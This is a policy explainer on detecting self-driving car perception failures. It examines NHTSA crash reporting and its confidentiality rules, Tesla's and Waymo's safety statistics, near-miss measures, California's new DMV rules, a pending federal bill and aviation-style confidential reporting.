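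A company could reduce that cost by lending the laboratory its simulator, which already works with its software. But the simulator may have the same blind spots as the software, so the laboratory would have to choose its own scenarios and check the simulator against physical tests that the company had not used to develop it.

A company can also blame any failure found in simulation on unrealistic sensor data, and it will sometimes be right. The laboratory can check by repeating the most serious failures on a track with a real car and a dummy. It might search 100,000 simulated scenes and take only the worst 20 to the track. If the car stops safely in all 20, the simulator needs correcting. If the car hits the dummy, the company's engineers have a failure they can reproduce.

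## What must companies report after a crash, and what becomes public?

NHTSA requires 106 American companies to report certain crashes, although American companies don't have to let an outside laboratory test their driving software. NHTSA gives that number in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), its request to renew the reporting scheme. The requirement comes from the standing order, which NHTSA first issued in 2021 and has amended three times. The current version took effect on 16 June 2025.

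### Who must report, and how quickly

The order names vehicle makers, suppliers of driving systems and companies that run self-driving fleets. Private owners and dealers do not have to report. A named company must report a crash on a public road only if its ADS or Level 2 system was on at some point during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA also counts a failed attempt to switch the system on. The 30-second rule stops a company from leaving out a crash because the system handed back control just before impact. It also covers some crashes the system had no part in, such as one where a driver switches it off and hits a tree 25 seconds later.

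The deadline depends on the harm done and the type of system:

| Result of the crash | ADS | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Five days | No report |
| Only property damage, over $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Only property damage, $1,000 or less, and the ADS car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |
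| Only property damage, $1,000 or less, and another vehicle hit the ADS car | No report | No report |

Under the order, a crash requires a physical impact, so a company doesn't have to report a robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus without touching anything. A car can be involved in a crash without being part of the impact, such as when it brakes for an object that isn't there and the driver behind swerves into another vehicle.

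The $1,000 threshold doesn't exempt all minor crashes. If a robotaxi scrapes a gate, the company must still include the crash in its monthly report, however small the damage. NHTSA designed the threshold to filter out crashes in which someone else hit a stationary car, which makes sense for finding perception failures. But it also removes some useful cases, such as a slight rear-end collision after a robotaxi brakes for an object that isn't there.

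The reporting deadline runs from when the company receives notice of a crash from any source, including a news story or a customer complaint, even if it hasn't verified the facts. Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit that tests products, objected that a company can avoid notice by not collecting crash data. Ford had live data links to cars with its BlueCruise driver assistance, but hadn't designed them to send crash data. It learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post, and of another in Philadelphia after a month, when NTSB investigators called. NHTSA replied that its definition of notice already covers every source of information. That doesn't answer the objection, because the definition doesn't oblige Ford to look for crashes.

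A late, incomplete or false report can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. At the full daily rate, penalties would reach that maximum in nearly 14 years for one missing report and in 50 days for 100.

The order runs for three years from April 2025. NHTSA also needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to collect the information. In May 2026, it applied to reinstate a three-year approval dating from March 2023. Companies have kept filing reports, including for crashes in August and September 2026. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a regulation, which would give the public another chance to comment on what companies must report.

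### What the 2025 amendment changed

NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) set stricter deadlines and required more paperwork:

| | 2023 order | 2025 order |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment or a vulnerable road user | First report in one day, update within ten | Five days, update only if there is new information |
| Level 2 crash whose only serious result is a towed vehicle | Five days | No report |
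| Minor ADS crashes | All, monthly | Monthly, with the damage limits above |
| Several companies connected with one crash | Each reports | Usually one reports |
| A month without crashes | A report to confirm it | No report |

NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains the reasons. The one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, even though NHTSA often didn't follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a particularly noteworthy crash. Duplicate reports added little and sometimes caused confusion, because staff could mistake a known crash for a new one.

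The Cruise crash in San Francisco supports NHTSA's view that reporting speed matters less than it seems, because the reports left out the dragging and an extra four days would not have changed that. The loss of the fixed update may matter more. A company must now file an update if it receives materially new information for certain fields, including the narrative, but NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* says the company doesn't have to investigate to get that information. Engineers usually find the cause of a perception failure only after examining the sensor log, so the first report may not mention it.

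NHTSA estimates that the scheme now takes companies 19,208 hours a year, down 39% from 31,319. Dropping categories of paperwork accounts for 5,639 hours of the 12,111-hour drop, and some of the rest comes from better estimates and companies' greater experience rather than the amendment. NHTSA expects 9,574 reports and updates a year, at about two hours each. It puts the labour cost at $2.4 million, or roughly $22,000 per company, which is a small sum for most carmakers but may not be for a start-up.

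### The three fields a company can keep secret

NHTSA publishes the reports every month without personal details. A company may ask the agency to withhold three items as confidential business information: the version of the driving system, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative, a free-text account of the crash. For the narrative, the company must mark the exact words it wants hidden and justify the request. Those words stay hidden until NHTSA's chief counsel rules on the claim.

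These three fields are the most useful for recognising a perception failure. The software version can show whether a failure began with a particular release, as Waymo says the school-bus defect did, and whether it continued after a fix. The design domain shows whether the company intended the car to handle the fog or roadworks it met. Without it, an outsider can't tell whether the system failed in conditions it was built for or should not have been running at all.

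The narrative matters even more. The other fields describe a Tesla robotaxi crash in Austin in September 2025 as a collision with a fixed object at 6 mph that caused only property damage. The narrative adds that the car was turning into a car park entrance and hit a metal chain. Waymo's cars had hit chains too, and a reader can connect the two companies' failures only if both narratives are public. Even then, the reader can't tell whether the Tesla failed to detect the chain or detected it and drove on.

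The other fields can also mislead. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* lists a collision with an "other fixed object" in Dallas in September 2026. But according to the narrative, the car drove over a pothole at about 29 mph near a work zone, and one of its two passengers later reported seeking medical care.

### Who still withholds the narrative

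For almost a year, Tesla was the only company to hide every narrative about an ADS crash. It argued that competitors could use the details to judge its progress. Waymo, Zoox, Avride and May Mobility published theirs, which makes it hard to believe that such accounts generally reveal trade secrets. Tesla reversed its policy for robotaxis in May 2026 and opened all 17 of its narratives, covering July 2025 to March 2026. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reproduces them in summary, and they fall into four groups:

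| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user hit the Tesla | 8 |
| The Tesla hit an object or a parked vehicle while driving itself | 6 |
| A remote operator drove the Tesla into something | 2 |
| A dog ran into the Tesla's path | 1 |

We can learn little about perception from the eight crashes in the first group, and Tesla would have helped its own reputation by publishing them sooner. Of the six in the second group, one followed a burst tyre. In the other five, the car touched a chain, a trailer hitch, an electrical pole, a kerb and a parked tow truck. Each of these five could involve a failure to detect a thin, low or protruding object, a misjudged distance, or a planning error.

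The two remote-operator crashes would have looked like ADS failures without their narratives. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* notes that neither car had a passenger. Both times, the safety monitor asked for help and the remote operator then drove the car into a fence or a construction barricade. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports four more Tesla filings in July, one formally classed as a remote-operator collision. Electrek (2026) counts a crash in Houston as the third of this kind, and notes that nobody outside Tesla can calculate a rate because the company doesn't disclose how often remote operators take over.

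Tesla still withholds the narratives from its crash reports on Level 2 driver assistance. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, found that Tesla had hidden 99.9% of them, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota hid almost none. Because Tesla files about 85% of all Level 2 reports, the public can read a narrative for only about one in seven reported Level 2 crashes.

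Lambert has been trying to recover some of the missing information by matching the details Tesla's reports still give (the city, month, vehicle, speed and time of day) to fatal crashes in the local press. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) links one report to a crash in New Jersey on 22 August 2026. A Model Y left its side of the road, crossed the median, hit a tree and then struck an oncoming car, killing its driver. Police said the Model Y's driver had lost control, and no news report mentioned driver assistance, but Tesla's report lists the system as "Verified Engaged".

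The match is a real discovery, but it doesn't show that the system steered the car off the road. Under the 30-second rule, the system can be reported as "engaged" even if the driver had taken over well before the car left its lane. The report's narrative might settle the question, but Tesla has withheld it from the public.

*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two other fatal crashes with the same problem. In each, a Tesla with driver assistance engaged was stopped in a live traffic lane. The car may have braked for an object that wasn't there, which would be a perception failure. It may have stopped deliberately because the driver wasn't responding, which would be a safety feature that worked badly. Or the driver may have stopped it. Tesla has redacted the explanation.

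Companies also claim confidentiality for information outside crash reports. When NHTSA asked 21 questions about whether Tesla's new Cybercab meets federal safety standards, the public version of the answer contained no information, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026).

### Why the counts can't be compared

Even a complete set of narratives wouldn't show which company's cars are safest. The order doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far they drive, so a large fleet with few crashes per mile can look worse than a small fleet with many. In its renewal notice, NHTSA called the order an early-warning mechanism and said it was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The agency refused requests to add mileage, saying this would change the order's focus and make it more burdensome. It can still ask for mileage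 during an investigation.

The argument that reporting mileage would be too burdensome is weak for an ADS. NHTSA expects 67 companies to report ADS crashes. If each spent two hours a month reporting its mileage, that would add about 1,600 hours a year, an increase of 8%. Fleet operators know how far their cars drive. Level 2 mileage would be harder to collect, because most of the driving is done in privately owned cars, some of which send little data back to the maker.

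Those gaps in data also affect the crash counts. Tesla's cars report a great deal automatically, while another maker may learn of a Level 2 crash only if the owner mentions that the system was on. Tesla's 85% share of the reports therefore partly reflects how well it detects crashes. Lambert adds that Tesla owners probably drive more miles with driver assistance than any other maker's customers. If a Level 2 system has no reported crashes, it may be safe or rarely used, or its maker may not know about the crashes it had.

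The reports also don't establish who was at fault, and NHTSA publishes them largely as the companies wrote them. Some companies have confused ADS with Level 2, which puts crashes in the wrong file.

Outsiders have to estimate the mileage to calculate a crash rate. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) describes a Bloomberg analysis of 14 Tesla robotaxi crashes over an estimated 800,000 miles, or about one crash every 57,000 miles. That is about four times the rate in Tesla's own benchmark of one minor collision every 229,000 miles.

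With only 14 crashes, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 34,000 to 105,000 miles per crash, and an error in the estimated mileage would widen that range. Even 105,000 is worse than the benchmark, but Tesla's figure and the benchmark probably count different things. Tesla had to report a pedicab clipping the mirror of a stopped car, which a count of ordinary drivers' collisions might leave out. Excluding crashes that others caused wouldn't make the comparison fair unless the analyst also excluded them from the benchmark.

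### California's collision reports

Companies testing self-driving cars in California must report each collision to the DMV within ten days and their total autonomous mileage every year, so a crash rate can be calculated. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) used these records in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* to check how well press coverage tracks what happens on the road.

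The answer was very badly. From January 2019 to February 2025, a database built from news reports recorded between zero and four self-driving incidents a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions a month to the DMV. The correlation between the two series was 0.12, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. The press evidently notices dramatic crashes and misses routine ones, so mandatory reports add a great deal. (The paper gives the length of this period as 85 months, although the dates span only 74, so its exact figures deserve some caution.)

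Abraham and colleagues then divided incidents by autonomous miles for December 2020 to November 2024. The raw count stayed almost flat, while the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. They conclude that the number of incidents is explained by more driving rather than by increasing danger. A falling rate is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The fall was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.274); a steady rate would produce a trend at least this strong about 27% of the time. The analysis also appears to use the incidents from news reports rather than the DMV's collisions. If so, the rate could have fallen partly because journalists lost interest in minor crashes.

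Mileage matters because a fleet's crash count can rise while its crash rate falls. If a fleet doubles its driving and has 50% more crashes, its rate per mile falls by a quarter. NHTSA wants federal rules to replace what it calls an "onerous patchwork" of state rules. If that happened without a federal requirement to report mileage, the public would lose the data needed to calculate crash rates.

Mileage is only a rough guide to how prone a car is to a particular perception failure. The best measure of how well a car handles chains, for example, is the number it hits divided by the number it encounters, but neither NHTSA nor California routinely publishes how many chains cars encounter.

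### Tesla's own safety statistics

Companies fill the gap with statistics of their own. Tesla's finance chief reportedly called a car using "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) ten times safer than one driven by a human, and Elon Musk showed a chart claiming 85% fewer crashes. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026) on 16 June, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine these claims. They relied mainly on a Reuters investigation from May and made four objections:

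| Tesla's choice | Why it could flatter FSD |
|---|---|
| It compares its own airbag crashes with national crashes in which a vehicle was towed | Towing is more common, so the human figure includes many milder crashes |
| It compares its cars with all cars on American roads | The average car is older and has fewer safety features |
| It counts a crash only if FSD was on within five seconds of impact | A driver may take over earlier to escape a dangerous situation and still crash |
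| It relies on data sent by the car | A severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends it |

The first objection is the most damaging because the mismatch can't be defended as a technical judgement. If towing were twice as common as airbag deployment, a Tesla as safe as the average car would appear twice as safe. The senators point out that federal data include a separate category for airbag crashes, which Tesla could have used.

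The third objection is more debatable. Tesla's five-second window can leave out crashes that FSD helped to cause, but NHTSA's 30-second window can include crashes that the driver alone caused. Tesla could publish both figures, and if they were close, the choice of window would hardly matter.

Tesla's figures can't establish whether FSD is safer than an ordinary driver, or by how much, though none of this shows that it is more dangerous. The senators asked NHTSA whether it had checked Tesla's claims or requested the underlying data, and set a deadline of 6 July for its reply. They also urged it to require disclosure of mileage, fleet size, road type and the method behind any public safety claim. Disclosing the method would be especially useful because outsiders could then repeat the calculation.

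Only three fields of a crash report can be confidential, so the question of why NHTSA lets Tesla redact "all details" of its crashes is overstated. But the agency could reject Tesla's confidentiality claims, as the question implies. Its order tells companies to limit each claim to specific protected information, and it is difficult to see how 99.9% of narratives could meet that test.

### Waymo's average and what it can hide

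Waymo's comparisons have a better basis because the company publishes its driverless mileage. It can divide its crashes by its miles and compare the result with an estimated rate for human drivers in the cities where it operates. In 2026, Waymo told The Independent that it had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than the human benchmark, a difference too large to be explained by small errors in the benchmark.

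The size of the advantage is less certain. Estimates of human crash rates depend heavily on police records, which miss many minor crashes, so analysts have to decide how many to add. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it is a fair measure of the driving a robotaxi might replace, but an attentive driver in a new car would do better. In their letter, the senators cite David Zipper's Bloomberg article *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* when they complain that NHTSA doesn't require independent checks of companies' statistics.

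Deaths are still too rare for a firm comparison. Kalra and Paddock calculated that even a fleet with no deaths would need to drive 275 million miles to support one, and Waymo had not reached that total by August 2026.

A good average can also hide a specific blind spot. Suppose human drivers and a robotaxi fleet cover the same distance in the same city and injure these numbers of pedestrians:

| Pedestrians injured | Human drivers | Robotaxi fleet |
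|---|---|---|
| Road workers in reflective clothing at night | 1 | 5 |
| Everyone else | 119 | 5 |
| Total | 120 | 10 |

The fleet injures one-twelfth as many pedestrians overall but five times as many road workers. The company could truthfully advertise the first figure while its cars had a serious perception failure. If it published only the total, more driving wouldn't expose the problem. Splitting the total by age, clothing or lighting would help, but the groups soon become very small, and an analyst who tries enough of them will find what looks like a blind spot by chance.

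With only ten crashes to study, reading the narratives would be quicker. If five of them mentioned a reflective jacket, an outsider could suspect within an afternoon that the jacket was the cause, and test that on a track with a dummy. But the reporting form has no field for clothing, so the outsider would learn about the jacket from the report only if the company mentioned it in the narrative and didn't ask NHTSA to withhold the text.

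## Can near misses and other non-crash events give earlier warning?

Near misses, such as a car passing within centimetres of a pedestrian, fall outside NHTSA's standing order. They can give earlier warning because they are usually much more common than crashes. Suppose a blind spot in a robotaxi's perception causes one crash every 10 million miles, and 100 near misses for every crash. On average, the first near miss comes after about 100,000 miles, and there is a 95% chance of at least one within 300,000 miles.

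Near misses also make it easier to compare software versions. If a fleet drives 24 million miles on each version, this blind spot should cause about 240 near misses but only two or three crashes. If an update doubled the danger, near misses would rise to about 480, far more than chance could explain, while crashes would rise to about five, which could easily be due to chance.

The ratio of 100 to one may not hold for every blind spot. *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) describes the "safety pyramid", in which a few fatal crashes sit above larger numbers of injury crashes, damage-only crashes and near misses. These proportions vary between blind spots, and nobody knows them in advance. A near miss needs something to prevent the crash, such as a late detection by the car or a quick step back by the pedestrian. A car that never detects chains across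 driveways will hit every one in its path, because the chain can't move out of the way, so the first warning will be a crash.

### How to measure a near miss

Traffic researchers proposed counting conflicts instead of crashes as early as 1968, according to *Evaluating the reliability of automatically generated pedestrian and bicycle crash surrogates* (2023). Three of the measures below come from that line of research, and the fourth requires a car's sensor log.

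| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | Time until two road users would collide if neither changed speed or direction | A car at 25 mph is 15 m from a pedestrian standing in its path: 1.3 seconds |
| Post-encroachment time | Time between one road user leaving the crossing zone and the other arriving | A pedestrian steps clear just before the car passes: 0.5 seconds |
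| Hard braking | Deceleration above a set limit | More than 5 m/s² for at least half a second |
| Late detection found on replay | Time between an object becoming visible in the recording and the system reporting it | At 25 mph, a pedestrian is visible at 40 m but the system reports her at 20 m: 1.8 seconds |

Time to collision is a forecast, so it is undefined when no collision is predicted, even if a pedestrian will clear the car's path with only half a second to spare. Post-encroachment time records this kind of close call, and analysts can measure it directly from the two paths. *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023) notes that post-encroachment time suits crossing conflicts but is less valid when one car follows another.

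Late detection can reveal a problem before any near miss occurs. In the table's example, the system fails to detect a visible pedestrian for nearly two seconds, but the car can still stop within 20 m by braking at about 3 m/s², which is too gentle to count as hard braking.

### How well the measures predict crashes

Among non-crash events, hard braking has the best evidence. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) compared braking events, detected from vehicle speed and smartphone sensors, with police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Stretches of road with more hard braking also had more crashes, even after the analysis adjusted for road type, ramps and changes in the number of lanes. But the braking data came from a recent month and the crash data from several earlier years, so the study does not show that a rise in braking comes before a rise in crashes.

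*Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites an earlier study that compared hard braking with 4.5 years of rear-end crashes at eight intersections with traffic lights. The study found a strong correlation, especially for braking more than 400 feet (about 120 metres) before the stop line. The sample is small, and drivers who brake late for a queue are obviously likely to have rear-end crashes. The result tells us little about crashes involving pedestrians.

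Researchers don't agree on how short a time to collision counts as dangerous. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) finds no consensus on thresholds between 1.0 and 2.5 seconds, and notes that many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely. It concludes that such measures can rank encounters by severity but can't reliably give the risk of a crash. Some researchers try to estimate that risk from the closest misses using extreme value theory, but this requires hard-to-check assumptions about the rarest events.

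The braking studies also compare places, whereas a robotaxi company needs to compare versions of its software. The link between hard braking and crashes could be quite different for robotaxis. A human may brake hard after looking at a phone, while a robotaxi may do so because it detected a child quickly or because it detected a vehicle that wasn't there. There seems to be no comparable public study of late detections, but a developer can start fixing them without one because a late detection is already a perception failure.

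### What a car can't record

An ADS can't log an object it never detected. If a pedestrian jumps back from a robotaxi that didn't detect her, the car doesn't brake, its object list doesn't include her, and its records show an ordinary trip.

Engineers can recover some of these cases from the sensor log. If the system detects the pedestrian once she is closer, they can trace her back through the earlier frames. They can also look for places where the lidar picked up a shape but the camera network found nothing. Both methods fail if no part of the system ever detects her. The evidence then has to come from outside the system, such as from a passenger, the pedestrian herself or a camera like those on Austin's school buses.

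Counting hard-braking events can make a worse car look better, because a car doesn't brake for a pedestrian it never detects. For example, a fleet might have 100 near misses with pedestrians a month, in which the cars detect 90 of the pedestrians late and brake hard, and miss the other 10 completely. If a faulty update makes the cars miss 50 of the 100, hard-braking events fall from 90 to 50, and the company's chart shows a 44% improvement.

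### California's disengagement reports

California made the first large attempt to collect warnings of this kind. Its 2014 testing rules required companies to report whenever the autonomous technology disengaged, as Automotive Fleet described at the time. This usually meant that a test driver had taken over. The driver might have seen a pedestrian the car had missed, so the reports could reveal failures that the car itself had not recorded.

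California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) covers more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, and warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies. One company may test on quiet suburban roads and another in central San Francisco, and they may give their drivers different instructions. If one company's drivers take over at the first sign of trouble, every 1,000 miles on average, and another's wait until a crash is close, every 10,000 miles, the second company's cars look ten times better even if the software is identical. A company could improve its figure by telling its drivers to wait, but that would make its testing more dangerous.

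The reports also excluded simulation, testing in other states and all driving under deployment permits. As Waymo moved from testing to carrying paying passengers, the reports therefore left out more of its driving.

### What California put in their place

The DMV dropped disengagement reports in rules that it finalised in April 2026. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that many disengagements were routine or precautionary, and that the industry was collectively opposed to expanding the reports. The new requirements are:

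| Event or data | Cars in testing | Deployed Level 4 robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Test driver takes over because of a system failure | Monthly report | Not applicable |
| Driverless car becomes immobilised | Report required | Quarterly report |
| Hard braking | Monthly report | No regular report |
| Miles driven | Monthly report | Quarterly report |
| Crash | Copy of the full NHTSA report | Copy of the full NHTSA report |
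| Police notice of a traffic violation | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |

The first row may not cover every perception failure. The January 2026 draft of California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defined a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the ADS from driving reliably, including when its performance is "degraded or inhibited". But a network can miss a pedestrian even when nothing is broken. If the test driver then brakes, the company could argue that the event involved no malfunction and not report it. SFMTA (2025), San Francisco's transport agency, called the new term "entirely subjective" in its comments on an earlier draft.

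The hard-braking report leaves out roads with speed limits below 35 mph and braking that slows the car by less than 3 m/s (about 7 mph). The DMV reasoned that unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads. That makes sense when a car brakes for a phantom object, but not when it brakes for a pedestrian. SFMTA pointed out that San Francisco has virtually no roads with limits of 35 mph or more apart from freeways, and asked the DMV to include any braking that involved a pedestrian or cyclist. The final rule kept the 35 mph threshold.

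Companies must also state what type of object the system recognised before it braked. The DMV chose this requirement because software can fill in the answer automatically, and it dropped a requirement to explain what caused each event. If a car brakes for a vehicle that isn't there, the report will therefore still list a vehicle. There will be no report if a car drives past a pedestrian without detecting her.

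California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to submit a year of braking events when it applies for a deployment permit, but no regular braking reports after that. Deployed fleets, which drive the most miles, therefore don't have to keep reporting the state's main near-miss measure.

The DMV's new power to demand information from companies may be more useful than the regular reports. The DMV can use it after a credible report from an agency or the public, or on a publicly accessible platform, which would include a video on social media. It can ask the company to identify all incidents of the same type, with the software version and any remedy. The DMV could therefore respond to a bystander's video by making the company search its records for similar failures.

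The state can also act before anyone is hurt. In November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* linked the decision to cars driving through roadworks, the behaviour that Waymo's June software recall was meant to correct. If the incidents happened after that update, it did not fully correct the problem.

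### The AV Safety Data Act

A bill in Congress would create a national report with some of the same data. Representative Kevin Mullin introduced the AV Safety Data Act (H.R. 4376) in July 2025. According to an unofficial summary by PLEJ LC, companies would send NHTSA three kinds of information every month:

- miles driven, broken down by model, software version, road type, location and whether anyone was in the car
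- crashes that injured a vulnerable road user or someone in another vehicle
- unplanned stoppages, with the place, conditions, duration, people who got involved and how the stoppage ended

NHTSA would have 90 days to write the rules and would start publishing the data in machine-readable form 120 days after the bill became law. It could scale back the scheme after ten years. The bill also covers Level 2 driver assistance, but only while the system is on or in the 30 seconds before an unplanned stop.

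The mileage would be the most valuable part because outsiders could use it to calculate a crash rate for each software version, which they can't do from NHTSA's current reports. Stoppages are a less direct guide to perception. They show when a car's software couldn't determine how to proceed, but a car that fails to detect a closed lane or a school bus's stop arm keeps going.

The bill was still in committee in March 2026, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the city's mayor backed a proposal by Mullin. That proposal focuses on self-driving cars' encounters with first responders, so it may be a separate bill.

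### Reports from police, firefighters and cities

First responders often see failures that involve no crash. SFMTA described firefighters responding to an overturned vehicle near a freeway ramp and finding as many as five or six self-driving cars lined up close by. They had to build barriers because they couldn't tell whether the cars would move. Police frequently reported that self-driving cars pulled around officers who were closing a lane. During motorcades, police had to put one motorcycle in front of each self-driving car to hold it in place.

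These reports can reveal mistakes that the car's data would not flag. For example, the system may correctly detect and track an officer as a pedestrian but fail to recognise that her raised hand is a signal to stop. Only someone who knows what the gesture meant can identify the error.

By July 2026, NHTSA had seen enough such incidents to call them a "clear pattern". Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) quotes a letter to the industry from the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison. Cars had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency", ISO 21448's term for a weakness in a system where nothing has broken. NHTSA planned to meet developers by the end of the month to discuss solutions. The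 agency named no companies or incidents, and Popa (2026), in *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, noted that it specified no penalties.

NACTO, an association of city transport departments, asks NHTSA in *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026) to update its guidance because first responders can't move the cars quickly from emergency scenes. According to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026), California will allow local fines of up to $10,000 from 2028, but only if a car obstructs responders for more than 30 minutes. That is a long time at a house fire, and a car that blocks a fire engine for ten minutes may have made the same perception error as one that blocks it for more than 30.

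Reporting also has to be easy. Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice when a self-driving car breaks a traffic law. SFMTA warned that the form relies too heavily on a written narrative, which could send officers back to the station to complete it. If officers issue fewer notices as a result, the total will fall even though the cars have not improved. SFMTA also asked the DMV to make companies report tickets from speed and red-light cameras, which don't depend on an officer having time to file a notice.

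### Aviation's confidential reports

Aviation has collected reports of near misses for half a century. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly crashed the same way on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's crew.

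The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a national reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976, NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts them from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. Each report carries the reporter's name on a separate strip. NASA's analysts can call the reporter with questions before they return the strip as proof of filing, remove identifying details and add the report to a public database.

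FAA rules bar the agency from using these reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. The FAA can still record a violation it learns of in another way, but it waives the fine or suspension if the person reported the violation to NASA within ten days and had no others in the previous five years. The violation must also have been inadvertent and involved no accident, crime or lack of competence.

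Copying aviation's reporting system directly would not work for robotaxis. A pilot knows that something went wrong and has a personal licence to protect, but a driverless car has no pilot. The people most likely to know about a failure are engineers and remote staff, who may fear their employer more than the regulator. Protection from a government fine would not stop the company from firing them.

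Anonymity is also harder with so few companies. Removing an airline's name from a report about a busy airport can hide who filed it, because many airlines fly there. A report about a driverless car passing a school bus in Austin would point to one of a handful of companies, and the date and location could identify the trip. Removing those details would protect the company but make the report much less useful.

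The waiver is harder to justify for a company, because a software fault can repeat in thousands of cars while a pilot's slip affects one flight. A company should not be able to earn immunity for its twentieth school-bus violation by reporting it promptly. Still, the United warning shows the value of sharing reports. Waymo's cars had hit chains before a Tesla robotaxi did, and a shared report could have prompted Tesla to test for them.

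### Noise, cost and driving for the metric

Near misses give early warning only if someone sorts them by circumstances, because most hard braking has nothing to do with a blind spot. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and brakes hard once every 1,000 miles, or 4,000 times a week. A blind spot that adds one event every 100,000 miles would bring the total to 4,040. Nobody would notice the increase, since chance alone would move the weekly total up or down by about 60. But if all 40 extra events involved people in reflective jackets, and such events normally happened twice a week, the increase would be obvious.

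If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each of the 4,000 events, sorting them would take about 670 hours a week, or 17 full-time staff. A large robotaxi company could afford that, and a start-up with a small fleet would have far fewer events to review. Software can also group similar events so that staff only check a sample, but it may sort the most important cases wrongly if it has the same perception failures as the car.

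The hardest objection to answer is that companies will program their cars to improve the metric at the expense of safety. California counts braking harder than 5 m/s², so a company could improve its figures by limiting routine braking to 4.9 m/s². From 35 mph, a car needs 25 metres to stop at that rate, compared with 17.5 metres at 7 m/s². The gentler braking would improve the statistics but could kill a pedestrian standing 20 metres away. A company could also reduce its stoppages by programming cars to keep moving when their perception systems have low confidence.

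Regulators can make the numbers harder to manipulate by pairing measures so that improving one through worse driving tends to worsen the other. A car that brakes too gently should have fewer hard-braking events but more close passes, and a car that keeps driving when uncertain should have fewer stoppages but more police notices. Regulators can also use the numbers to decide what to investigate, instead of ranking companies or fining them for each event. Companies then have less to gain from good numbers and less reason to make their cars brake too late.

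## What can investigators and regulators see inside the system?

A bystander's video or a cluster of near misses can prompt a regulator to investigate, but the evidence of what caused the failure is usually in the company's records. NHTSA and the NTSB can both demand those records. In its inquiries into Waymo, NHTSA has asked mainly for documents, video and explanations, which may not be enough to diagnose a perception failure.

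### From a petition to a recall query

NHTSA learns of possible defects from complaints, crash reports, news stories and petitions. Its files fall into several types:

| Type of file | Purpose | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| Defect petition | Decide whether to grant a member of the public's request for an investigation | Tesla robotaxis in school zones, October 2026 |
| Preliminary evaluation | Establish the scope of a problem and find similar incidents | Waymo and stopped school buses, October 2025 |
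| Engineering analysis | Study a suspected defect in depth and decide whether to seek a recall | Tesla driver assistance in poor visibility, March 2026 |
| Recall query | Check whether a recall cured the defect | Waymo and stopped school buses, November 2026 |
| Audit query | Check whether a company has met its legal duties | Tesla's Cybercab, September 2026 |

A case doesn't have to go through every stage. Waymo notified NHTSA of its school-bus recall 54 days after the preliminary evaluation opened, before any engineering analysis. If a company refuses to recall a defective vehicle, NHTSA can order a recall after a public hearing, and the company can challenge the order in court. Most companies recall the vehicle before NHTSA orders them to.

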